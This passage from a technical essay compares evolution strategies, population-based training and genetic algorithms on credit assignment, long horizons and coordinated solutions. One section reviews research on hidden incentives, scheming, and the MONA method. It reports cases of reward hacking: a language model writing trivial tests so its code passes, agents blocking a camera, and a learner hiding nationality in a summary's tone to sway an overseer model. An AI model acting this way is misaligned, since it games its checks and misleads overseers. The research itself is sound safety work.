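Here d is the number of policy parameters, and p is the number of values in one action, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints. H is the number of steps in an episode. In these formulas ε is a tolerance, not the noise vector of ES. The search succeeds when the squared length of the gradient is at most ε on average, so that small changes to the weights hardly affect the return. The O notation leaves out constant factors. A sample is one update, which takes two episodes with parameter noise or one episode with action noise.

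The exponents follow from how fast each method converges. With parameter noise and a random environment, the average squared gradient after n updates shrinks in proportion to d^(2/3)/n^(1/3). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives d²/ε³. With action noise, it shrinks in proportion to H√p/n^(1/4), and the same calculation gives p²H⁴/ε⁴. H appears because the algorithm perturbs the action at one randomly chosen step and multiplies the result by H to account for the other steps. Doubling the episode length H therefore raises the action-noise limit sixteenfold, while doubling the number of parameters d raises the parameter-noise limit fourfold. Neither change affects the other limit.

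These are upper limits, so comparing them doesn't prove that one method is faster. Vemula and colleagues cite a result by Tu and Recht that some dependence on H is unavoidable for action noise in one standard control problem, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. But the fourth power is specific to this algorithm and proof, and is far steeper than the linear growth in variance that Salimans and colleagues derive. The proofs also assume that an episode's total cost stays below a fixed bound regardless of its length, and that the return changes smoothly with the weights. Finally, a policy may be poor even if the gradient there is close to zero.

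The experiments agree with the direction of both limits. To remove the effect of episode length, the researchers turned handwritten digit recognition into a single-step task. A network with 21,840 weights takes an image, outputs a digit and receives a reward of +1 or −1. REINFORCE did better on this task than augmented random search, the refined method of Mania and colleagues. In linear regression, methods with action noise continued to perform well as the number of inputs grew, while the method with parameter noise got worse.

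To test the effect of episode length, they trained linear policies for the swimmer and the half-cheetah, using 10,000 · H steps of experience at each length H and ten random seeds. Action noise gave higher returns in short episodes, but parameter noise overtook it as episodes grew longer and stayed well ahead up to 200 steps. The experiment confirms the trend, but it is much weaker evidence that ES would beat a well-tuned modern policy gradient at 200 steps, because the action-noise method was the simple algorithm from the proof, without a critic.

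### The price of a single score

ES scores the whole policy by the total return of each episode, so it needs many episodes to separate the effect of a useful detour from that of a later collision. A policy gradient with a good critic can often separate them sooner, because the reward drops right after the collision.

Luck also distorts the update. In a control problem with random disturbances, Vemula and colleagues found that search with parameter noise needed more samples as the disturbances grew. With almost no randomness, their bound on the number of samples improves from d²/ε³ to d²/ε².

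A designer can average over more episodes or remove the randomness itself. Qiu and colleagues make each perturbed language model always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so all differences in score come from the weights. In a simulator, a designer can start both members of a mirrored pair from exactly the same state. Neither method is possible with a robot in a real room.

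The third problem is the number of parameters. The variance of ε/σ does not depend on H, but summed over all weights it is d/σ², so a network with ten times as many weights has ten times the total noise. Salimans and colleagues reply that the count can be misleading. Feeding every input to a linear model twice, with separate weights, doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. ES then behaves as before once the designer reduces the noise and the learning rate to match. On Atari, they got slightly better results from the larger of two networks. The count seems to matter even less after pretraining, since Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per update to train models with billions of weights.

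### How cut-off episodes bring back a short horizon

ES counts late rewards in full only if episodes run to the end. Salimans and colleagues capped episodes at twice the current average length, and in the charger example a cap like that could prevent the robot from ever learning to reach the door. If most copies dock within 10 steps, the average length is about 10, the cap is about 20, and a copy that sets off for the door scores zero. The copies that dock keep the average short, so the cap stays low. Such a cap is harsher than discounting because it gives no weight to any reward beyond it.

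Episodes can also be too long to finish before every update. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) studies truncated ES, a common shortcut that cuts the episode into segments of K steps and updates the weights after each. In every segment, truncated ES draws fresh noise, starts all copies from the state the unperturbed policy has reached, and scores only the rewards within the segment. It therefore gives a weight change no credit for rewards that come after the segment ends.

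Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES) modifies truncated ES so that each copy continues from its own state, instead of returning to a common one, and keeps a running total of all the noise it has received. PES multiplies each segment's rewards by this total, while truncated ES multiplies them by the latest noise alone.

Suppose we divide the charger episode into two segments, with the choice at the charger in the first and the arrival at the door in the second. One copy, with noise of +0.1 on the weight that matters, drives past the charger and earns 0, then 100. Another, with noise of −0.1, docks and earns 1, then 0. In the first segment, truncated ES computes 0.1 · 0 − 0.1 · 1 = −0.1 and so lowers the weight. It discards both copies' positions and noise before the second segment.

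PES gets the same −0.1 from the first segment. In the second segment, it multiplies the 100 points by the first copy's total noise, which is 0.1 plus a new draw. The new draw averages to zero, so the 100 points contribute 10 on average. The total therefore averages 9.9, which raises the weight.

The correction works because a reward can depend only on noise that came before it, and the running total includes all of that noise. Vicol and colleagues prove that PES is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed objective, which averages over policies whose weights vary from segment to segment. If the objective is quadratic, PES is also unbiased for the plain gradient. In practice, a small error remains because the weights change after every segment, so each copy's position partly reflects older weights. The error stays small only if the learning rate is low.

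The running total makes PES unbiased but can increase its variance, because the total is again a sum over time. The researchers measured this variance for a small recurrent network that read 10,000 characters of text. As they divided the text into more segments, the variance first fell and then grew linearly. Very short segments can therefore bring back the growth in variance that ES avoids when it runs complete episodes. If the policy and the task are differentiable, backpropagation through the latest segment can reduce the variance, and in the same test it did so by a factor of 10 to 100.

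In their control experiment, a linear policy steered the swimmer through episodes of 1,000 steps, cut into segments of 100. Truncated ES failed. PES matched the performance of ES on full episodes and used slightly less experience. They also tested PES on a toy problem in which gradients estimated from short segments have the wrong sign. Truncated backpropagation over 1 or 10 steps did not converge, while PES performed almost identically to an exact method. PES also did better than truncated ES at training a learned optimizer, a network that trains other networks, over runs of 1,000 steps cut into segments of four.

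If episodes are cut short only to keep machines from sitting idle, a simpler solution is to update the weights as soon as enough copies have finished and let the others continue. Some scores then come from copies of an older centre. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method gave a success rate of 71.9% on an online shopping task for a language model, compared with 72.7% when every machine waited. In a stress test where half of each batch was out of date, by up to 128 updates, the rate was still 66.4%. However, the method discards results that are too old, so a strict age limit could again penalise slow episodes.

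### Long tasks for language models

For language models, discounting usually doesn't distinguish ES from policy-gradient methods. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method, samples several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token in that response. A mistake in the first line that ruins the final answer therefore counts in full, as it does in ES. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reintroduces discounting by weighting the final reward differently from token to token, with a discount that accumulates over long, uncertain passages. This may be one reason why the model's responses became shorter.

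The remaining difference is noise. GRPO sums a term for every sampled token and uses the same baseline, the average reward for the prompt, throughout the response. In a long conversation, some attempts are clearly succeeding or failing after a few turns, so that average no longer predicts their final reward well. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that a fixed baseline works well on single-turn tasks such as mathematics but loses much of its effect in long interactions with tools. *SocialRL* (2026) derives that the variance of PPO, which uses a critic, grows with the number of turns, and that GRPO's variance has an additional term that also grows with the number of turns.

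Qiu and colleagues list tolerance of long-horizon rewards among the advantages of ES, but their main reasoning test is an arithmetic puzzle with a single response, and they did not vary its length. Zheng and colleagues varied the length by training a model with four billion weights on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The model could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only for a complete solution. ES and GRPO used similar amounts of training computation. The table gives the percentage of 32 test puzzles solved, averaged over three evaluations.

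| Method | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 |
| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
| ES, fixed σ | 85.4 | 55.2 | 42.7 |
| ES, shrinking σ | 89.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

A different method performs best at each puzzle length, and ES performs best on the longest puzzles. PPO failed on those because its critic learned nothing useful from a reward that came only at the end. By the sixtieth update, the model trained with GRPO was using all 45 turns it was allowed, while the model trained with ES ended at an average of 15.4 turns, close to the minimum.

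ES leads by 12.5 points, or four puzzles, and most of that lead comes from shrinking σ during training. With a fixed σ, the lead is 2.1 points, less than one puzzle. The argument about variance applies equally to both versions of ES, so it can't explain the difference between them. The researchers acknowledge that more empty cells make a Sudoku harder as well as longer.

ES had a similar advantage on tasks where the model calls tools, usually over more than ten turns. ES scored 76.8% on held-out mathematics problems, compared with 68.8% for GRPO, and used about half the computation.

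Hoy and colleagues got the opposite result on WebShop, a simulated online shop where a model of similar size has up to 15 turns to find and buy the right product. GRPO completed 77.3% of 128 test tasks when all machines waited for each other, and 82.8% when they did not. Three versions of ES in which all machines waited completed between 72.7% and 74.2%. These versions used between 0.4 and 2.8 times as much computation as GRPO, so a lack of computation does not explain the gap. Each score comes from one training run, and a gap of five points is about six tasks.

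The variance argument does not predict this pair of results. It depends on the number of sampled tokens, not turns, and the shopping task allowed far more tokens, with up to 15 turns of 1,024 tokens compared with 45 turns of 64 tokens in the longest Sudoku. Unless the shopping responses stayed far below their limit, GRPO won on the longer task. The difference in rewards may be part of the reason. WebShop gave partial credit for a nearly correct purchase, so failed attempts still differed in score, while an almost complete Sudoku earned nothing. Neither group varied the number of decisions while keeping the task the same, as the Pong experiment did, so these results cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

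## Selection that rewards long-term effects a learner was meant to ignore

A designer who wants a learner to ignore the future can set γ = 0, so that each action gets credit only for the immediate reward. This myopia can be a safety measure. If a news recommender learns only from the next click, its training doesn't reward it for changing what readers will want to click on next month. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that putting a myopic learner inside population-based training (PBT) can defeat this measure, even though the rewards stay the same.

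### Incentives that a learner does not act on

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's own behavior changes the distribution of its inputs. A recommender can become more accurate either by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Some of these shifts are welcome. A collision alarm that works well makes drivers brake, so the collisions it predicts become rarer.

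Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behavior would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behavior more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behavior is too hard to learn, which makes the incentive look hidden. The researchers therefore built "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

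A learner may still show a behavior when the incentive for it is hidden. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' opinions may still change them incidentally by showing them a good argument. The researchers often prefer such a recommender to one with an incentive to keep opinions as they are.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the reinforcement learning unit test, the learner plays against its own previous action.

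| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. In this test, the designer wants a myopic learner, so a learner passes by defecting and fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

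The learner observes nothing, so its policy is just the probability p of cooperating. Its average reward per step is p − p/2 − 1/2, where p comes from the previous action and −p/2 from the current one. Raising p therefore increases the long-run average reward at a rate of 1/2. A policy gradient with γ = 0 ignores the effect on the next step, so it follows a slope of −1/2 and lowers p. In the experiments, such learners almost never learned to cooperate on their own.

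Joe Carlsmith considers a possible exception in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. If a learner can't tell whether its predecessor cooperated, the steps that follow cooperation will bring more reward than it expected. Carlsmith wonders whether this surprise could reinforce whatever led to those steps. For the plain policy gradient in this test, it does not on average, because a good starting point adds the same amount to the reward for either action. The extra reward strengthens whichever action the learner happens to take, and these updates cancel out over its random choices.

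### What PBT adds

Krueger and colleagues then trained many of these learners in parallel. Every T steps, PBT ranked them by their reward on the last of those steps. It replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly perturbed the learning rates, but not the weights. Each learner still updated its own policy with γ = 0. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating more than they defected.

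When T is greater than 1, the same policy (apart from small updates) chose both the last action and the one before it. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time therefore scores −0.05 on average, and one that cooperates 10% of the time scores −0.45. PBT tends to copy the more cooperative learner, although each of that learner's own updates makes it less cooperative.

Population size matters because PBT needs some cooperators to copy. Learners start with random policies, and about 1.4% of them start out cooperating at least 90% of the time. A population of 10 has about a 13% chance of containing at least one such learner, while a population of 1,000 contains about 14 on average. In experiments with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, larger populations failed the test more often.

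Shorter intervals also led to more cooperation, because selection happens more often before the learners drift towards defection. The speed of this drift depends on the learning rate, which started between 0.01 and 1.0. Ignoring random fluctuations, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time falls to 50% after about 27 steps at the highest rate and about 2,700 at the lowest. PBT copies learning rates along with policies, so part of the effect may come from selecting low learning rates.

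### Why PBT can also be short-sighted

Other researchers criticise PBT for the opposite fault, favouring short-term gains. Jaderberg and colleagues called it greedy in their original paper, and found that populations of 10 or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results. Dalibard and Jaderberg explain one cause in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). Lowering the learning rate improves performance immediately, so PBT lowers it from the start, and the networks end up performing worse than they would with a good hand-set schedule.

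In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to the interval between selections. If selection happens too often, PBT removes learners whose settings would have improved performance later, and fills the population with near-copies of the current leaders. Over long runs, it can perform worse than random search, which never selects during training. They divide 32 learners into four groups of eight that select at different frequencies, with the slowest group selecting once for every 50 selections in the fastest. On simulated robots, this gave better final performance than ordinary PBT.

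The two findings are compatible because the delays differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating arrives on the next step, so even a short interval includes it. A high learning rate may improve a learner's score only after many intervals, by which time PBT has removed the learners with high rates. PBT can therefore reward delayed effects even if the designer set γ to zero, but only if those effects raise a learner's score before selection removes it.

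### Is the longer horizon enough?

To separate the effect of evolution from that of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to adjust the learners' parameters to increase the sum of their rewards over the last T steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than 1. An outer objective that spans several steps is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, even without copying or replacing learners.

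PBT produced cooperation even at T = 1, when the interval contains only one action. The researchers hypothesize that PBT exploits a correlation between a learner's policy and the state of its environment. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it starts from a better position. PBT credits the whole policy with that better position, while REINFORCE compares actions taken under the same policy.

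The researchers illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one of them, L1, switches to defection. There is no inner learning, and PBT replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best after every step. The researchers trace the first two rounds, and the table continues by the same rule, breaking ties by lowest number.

| Round | L1 | L2 | L3 to L5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
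| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | L2 becomes a copy of L1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | L1 becomes a copy of L2 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | L1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | L1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | L2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | L2 stays a cooperator |

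A defector gains only once in each environment, because its first defection makes the next step worse. Defection therefore spreads to a second learner and then dies out. With inner learning switched on, new defectors would keep appearing, so the example shows how cooperation can persist but not how much cooperation to expect.

A second control used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, each estimate is the average reward that followed the action. The learner acted randomly 10% of the time, and there was no outer loop. If each action followed a past defection as often as a past cooperation, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the learner would defect.

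But the averages can mislead, because most of the learner's defections come in runs. During a run, almost every defection follows another and earns −1/2, which lowers the estimate for defection until the learner switches to cooperation. An occasional random defection then earns 1/2 and raises the estimate again. The two estimates can therefore stay close together while the learner cooperates most of the time.

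This happened in 10 of 30 runs, and in longer runs it persisted for 50,000 steps. The researchers had set the initial state to cooperation and given the learner one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without an initialisation like this, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behavior, but not that Q-learning usually fails.

Later researchers have apparently not repeated the PBT test. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies two Q-learners that play each other and move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy, given suitably optimistic starting values. It supports the importance of starting values, but it does not replicate the test with γ = 0. It uses γ = 0.6, and 0.8 for its neural networks, so future rewards already count for the learner.

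### Predictions and news readers

The other unit test concerns supervised learning, where a learner predicts values instead of choosing actions. On each step, it predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because its predictions stayed near zero. With PBT and large populations, the predictions often rose above 0.5, even though PBT ranked learners only by their error on the last step of each interval.

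Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. On each step, one reader arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Showing an article increases that reader type's interest in similar articles. Readers of that type also return more or less often depending on how much they like what they see. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

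The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without PBT, starting from the same random seeds. PBT selected for accuracy every ten steps and only copied networks, without tuning learning rates. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readers were usually all of one type.

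A recommender that learns faster will change its readers sooner, so it is fairer to compare recommenders with the same accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, PBT caused less change than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. Another possible explanation is that some recommenders passed 60% because their readers had already changed, since a uniform audience is easier to predict. But ordinary recommenders reached the same accuracy with less change, which suggests that PBT got more of its accuracy from altering the audience.

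The simulation is built so that readers change regardless of the training method, so it can't show how often real recommenders would have this problem. The result also depended on the initial mix of readers being roughly even, and on that mix changing faster than individual readers' interests.

### Moving learners between environments

The researchers propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. In the earlier example of robots that push chairs out of their way, each robot would move to another room after every move, so the floor it cleared would help a competitor.

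With context swapping, a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that environment. Cooperation then lowers a learner's score relative to the others, so population-based training (PBT) selects against it. Swapping brought cooperation close to its level without PBT, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of 1, cooperation reached 20%. Swapping also worked in the supervised test, and in every Q-learning run it kept the learner from cooperating most of the time.

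Swapping failed in the news simulation. It did not noticeably reduce the change in readers under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. The 20 audiences start out identical but become different over time, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. The method needs copies of the environment that stay similar and do not influence each other, which is hard to arrange when the worry is that learners will change their environments.

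### The argument that evolution favours foresight

In 2019, a commenter on Abram Demski's forum post *IID vs Myopia* argued that evolutionary methods might favour non-myopic models in general. After some discussion, the argument had this form:

1. In some training setups, a model's behavior affects the examples it will meet later.
2. A parameter value is more likely to survive training if it causes behavior that helps on later examples.
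3. This tendency is stronger in evolutionary methods than in gradient descent.
4. Evolutionary methods are therefore less likely to produce a model that considers only the next reward.

The commenter supported the third step with an example. The labels in round 1 are random, so no model can predict them, but a large value of one parameter makes the examples in round 2 easier. The parameter has no direct effect in round 2, and its gradient is zero in both rounds, so gradient descent does not change it. The commenter argued that in an evolving population, models with a large value of the parameter would do better in round 2 and leave more copies.

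Demski replied that the whole population would benefit. If all models face the same examples in round 2, the examples are also easier for those with a small value, so the large value does not spread. The commenter agreed and withdrew the argument in November 2019.

The objection applies only when learners share an environment. In the PBT experiments, each learner has its own environment, so the learner that cooperates gets the benefit, and the third step of the argument holds. Context swapping deliberately creates the free riders that Demski described. The argument is therefore wrong about evolution in general, but it holds for populations in which individuals keep the environments they have changed.

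Demski also objected that a useful parameter value might mutate away near the end of training, when there is little future left to benefit from it. The commenter replied that this is less likely if making a model fully myopic takes many changes, and that a non-myopic model might be a concern even if it exists only during training.

Evolutionary methods usually need to reset the environment between episodes to test many candidates, and a reset removes any benefit from changing the environment. For example, a trading system that evolves on past stock prices cannot learn to move the market, because its trades never affect the recorded prices. If a robot has to learn in one continuous run without resets, it is unclear how to apply selection at all.

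This makes credit assignment difficult, because in a continuous run a good result today may be due to a policy that was active last week. The simple solution is to credit whichever policy is active when the reward arrives, and Demski points out that this assumption is itself myopic. Because a policy then gets credit only for results that arrive while it or its copies are in use, long intervals weaken some delayed effects and strengthen others.

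### From PBT to evolution strategies

The population-based training (PBT) results do not apply directly to evolution strategies (ES), which have no inner learner with its own discount factor γ. Standard ES resets the environment between episodes and scores policies only on what happens within each episode.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an episode of H steps with a random starting state has an expected return of 1/2 + (H − 1)p − Hp/2 − H/2, where p is the probability of cooperating. The slope in p is H/2 − 1, so ES learns to defect in one-step episodes, favors neither action in two-step episodes, and learns to cooperate in longer ones. For ES to ignore delayed effects, each episode must be a single step from a starting state that the policy has not influenced.

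The designer's idea of an episode (the "intuitive episode" in *Scheming AIs*) may differ from the period that affects training (the "incentivized episode"). In one example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and the designer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. Selection can then favour an agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last, even though a single game looks like an episode. *Scheming AIs* adds that this kind of outer-loop selection may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, which is consistent with small populations and long intervals failing to produce cooperation.

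If ES runs without resets, whether it rewards long-term effects depends on how noise and environments carry over between segments. In truncated ES, all copies start each new segment from the same state, so none gains an advantage from an earlier improvement, and the incentive to act for later segments stays hidden. Vicol and colleagues treat this as a defect, which they call truncation bias or short-horizon bias. They note that it also affects gradient-based hyperparameter tuning. Their method, Persistent Evolution Strategies, corrects the defect and would therefore reveal an incentive that a designer had meant to hide.

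Genetic algorithms are closer to PBT if their best individuals survive for many generations and keep their own environments. The five-learner example is in effect such an algorithm, since it has no inner learning. If environments are reset between generations, a genetic algorithm has the same boundary as ES. Either method can also gain an outer loop when researchers compare several training runs and keep the best.

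### A short horizon on purpose

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use myopia to prevent multi-step reward hacking. The learner maximises only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval score for how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Foresight comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from later rewards. The researchers prove that a MONA learner has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all of them.

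In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the result of the second step affected training on the first.

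A grid world called Camera Dropbox allows longer plans. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents became more likely to do this as the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports hacking rates from the original team's released results for neural-network policies. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, compared with 0.0% for MONA with ideal approval.

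MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and its result became the approval score. The task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary. The learner encoded nationality in the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. The reward still depended on consequences, though no longer on the learner's own later actions. Even with good approval, MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and the learner misses useful plans that the overseer does not understand. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems.

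Heath replaced ideal approval with a learned model of it. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These pilots ran for at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

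ES would need a special setup to use MONA, such as scoring single actions from fixed starting states. If it added up approval over a whole episode, a policy could gain by influencing the overseer's later scores, which would restore the incentive that MONA removes. PBT poses a similar problem for MONA learners trained by policy gradient, because MONA's proof covers only the learner's own objective. If PBT ranked learners in Camera Dropbox by their total points, it would copy any learner that happened to block the camera and push in both boxes.

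## Solutions that pay only when several parts are right together

Evolutionary search usually reaches a good policy through a series of small improvements, each of which has to raise the score. It can't reach a rare coordinated solution this way, because that is a high-scoring policy whose parts bring no gain until all of them are in place. A policy with most of the parts scores no better than one with none, and sometimes worse. Methods that rely on small mutations or on averaging tend to miss these solutions, but recombination can find some of them with far less computation. Gradient methods have much of the same difficulty.

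### Coordinated, sparse and deceptive rewards

Suppose that to open the closed door in its room, a robot has to press the handle down and push at the same time. Doing only one achieves nothing. The parts here are actions, but they can also be weights in one network that have to change together, or agents in a team that all have to make the same choice.

A sparse reward gives little signal anywhere. If the robot earns points only at the far end of a long building, nearly every policy scores zero, even if changing a single weight would get it there. A deceptive reward gives plenty of signal, but in the wrong direction. For example, a robot that earns points for being close to the door may drive into an alcove beside it and stay there. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) also distinguishes sparse rewards, which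 may leave no slope to follow, from deceptive ones, whose slope leads the learner into a local optimum.

A task can require several parts to be right together even when rewards are frequent. The robot may gain or lose points at every step for how it drives, but those points don't indicate that it should press the door handle. In practice, coordination and deception often occur together, because an attempt with one part missing can lower the score. If pushing a closed door counts as a collision, a policy that pushes without pressing the handle scores worse than one that never goes near the door.

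*Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (2018), a survey, points out that every method except truly random guessing assumes some smoothness around the optimum. This assumption fails around a coordinated solution, at least within the range of a small mutation.

### A gap of three bits

Theorists study the problem with jump functions, which replace the policy with a string of n bits. Each bit is a part that is either right (1) or wrong (0). In the definition that Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, use, a string with m ones scores

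- m + k, if m is at most n − k or equal to n
- n − m, if m lies in between.

With n = 100 and k = 3, the score rises steadily to 100 at 97 ones, drops to 2 at 98 ones and 1 at 99, and jumps to 103 when all the bits are ones. A string of 100 zeros scores 3, more than a string with a single zero.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one string. It flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if that scores at least as well. Without the gap, it would find the string of all ones after about 1,070 trials on average, according to a formula that Doerr and Kötzing cite. With the gap, it gets to 97 ones quickly and then has to wait. It rejects every string with 98 or 99 ones, so a single mutation must flip all three zeros and leave the 97 ones alone. The probability of this is

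(1/n)ᵏ · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.01³ · 0.99⁹⁷ ≈ 3.8 · 10⁻⁷,

or one in about 2.65 million. Each additional bit in the gap makes the wait 99 times as long.

| Bits that must change together | Expected trials at the edge of the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 270 |
| 2 | 26,800 |
| 3 | 2.65 million |
| 4 | 262 million |
| 5 | 26 billion |

For a fixed gap size k, the wait therefore grows like nᵏ. A run from a random string almost always faces this wait. Doerr and Kötzing prove that such a run reaches the lower side of the gap with probability 1 − O(2⁻ⁿ), for any gap size.

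A larger population that changes only by mutation does not shorten the wait, because some individual still has to make the whole jump at once. Doerr (2019) notes in *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* that the nᵏ limit holds for the standard mutation-only algorithms, with any number of parents and offspring. Higher mutation rates, or occasional very large mutations, speed up the jump by a factor that depends on k, but for a fixed k the time still grows at least as fast as nᵏ.

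Part of the wait comes from deception. If strings with 98 and 99 ones also scored 100, the algorithm would accept them and move among about 167,000 equally good strings. Mutation is symmetric, so it would spend about equal time on each, and the expected wait would be about 270,000 trials. That is a tenth of the wait at the real gap, but still about 250 times as long as the whole search takes when every correct bit raises the score.

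### What recombination adds

Suppose a population contains two strings with 97 ones each and zeros in different places. Uniform crossover builds a child by taking each bit from either parent at random. The parents agree on 94 positions, all of them ones, and differ on six, so the child is all ones with probability (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. Mutation alone has a one in 2.65 million chance of turning either parent into that string.

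In general, the chance for two such parents is one in 4ᵏ, which no longer depends on n. *Achieving Tight O(4ᵏ) Runtime Bounds on Jumpₖ* (2024) proves that the runtime of the genetic algorithm it studies must include a term of 4ᵏ divided by the crossover probability.

But crossover changes nothing when the parents are identical, and in an ordinary genetic algorithm, copies of one string can take over the population. Jansen and Wegener used jump functions to give the first rigorous proof that crossover can speed up a search, but their result required unusually low crossover rates. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (Doerr, Echarghaoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that a standard algorithm stays diverse for a time that grows exponentially with its population size. A population of order log n is then enough to cut the search time from nᵏ to nᵏ⁻¹.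 At n = 100 and k = 3, this suggests tens of thousands of trials instead of millions, though the proof leaves out constant factors. Adding mechanisms that protect diversity reduces the time further, to the order of n log n + 4ᵏ.

The compact genetic algorithm stores a frequency for each bit instead of a population. This frequency is the probability that the bit is a one, and it starts at 1/2. In each round, the algorithm draws two strings from these frequencies and scores both. At each bit where they differ, it shifts the frequency slightly towards the better string. If every frequency has risen to 0.95, the average string has 95 ones, only about 11% of strings fall into the gap, and about one in 170 is all ones. The distribution is wide enough to produce strings beyond the gap, much as wide noise let ES cross a strip of zero reward in the experiments of Lehman and colleagues.

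Doerr proves that this algorithm crosses gaps smaller than (ln n)/20 in a time of order n log n, about what it needs without any gap. However, a gap of three meets this condition only if n exceeds e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. An earlier proof by Hasenöhrl and Sutton covers wider gaps, but its upper bound on the runtime always exceeds n⁵, so for a gap of three it is weaker than the bound for plain mutation. These theorems describe how the runtime grows and do not prove an advantage at 100 bits, although the calculation with frequencies of 0.95 suggests one. Doerr also shows in *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) that the runtime is at least exponential in the gap size, however the user sets the algorithm's parameters.

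It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. In a bit string, position 12 means the same thing in both parents, but two networks can store the same skill in different neurons, so a mixture of their weights may have neither parent's skills. The genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues ran on Atari games did not use crossover, so the results on recombination do not apply to it.

### Evolution strategies on flat ground

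The problem is slightly different for ES because it changes continuous weights. Suppose the robot opens the door only if k particular weights are all above zero, and each is now one noise scale σ below zero. Any one of these weights will be above zero in about 16% of the copies. The table shows what happens when several weights must be above zero.

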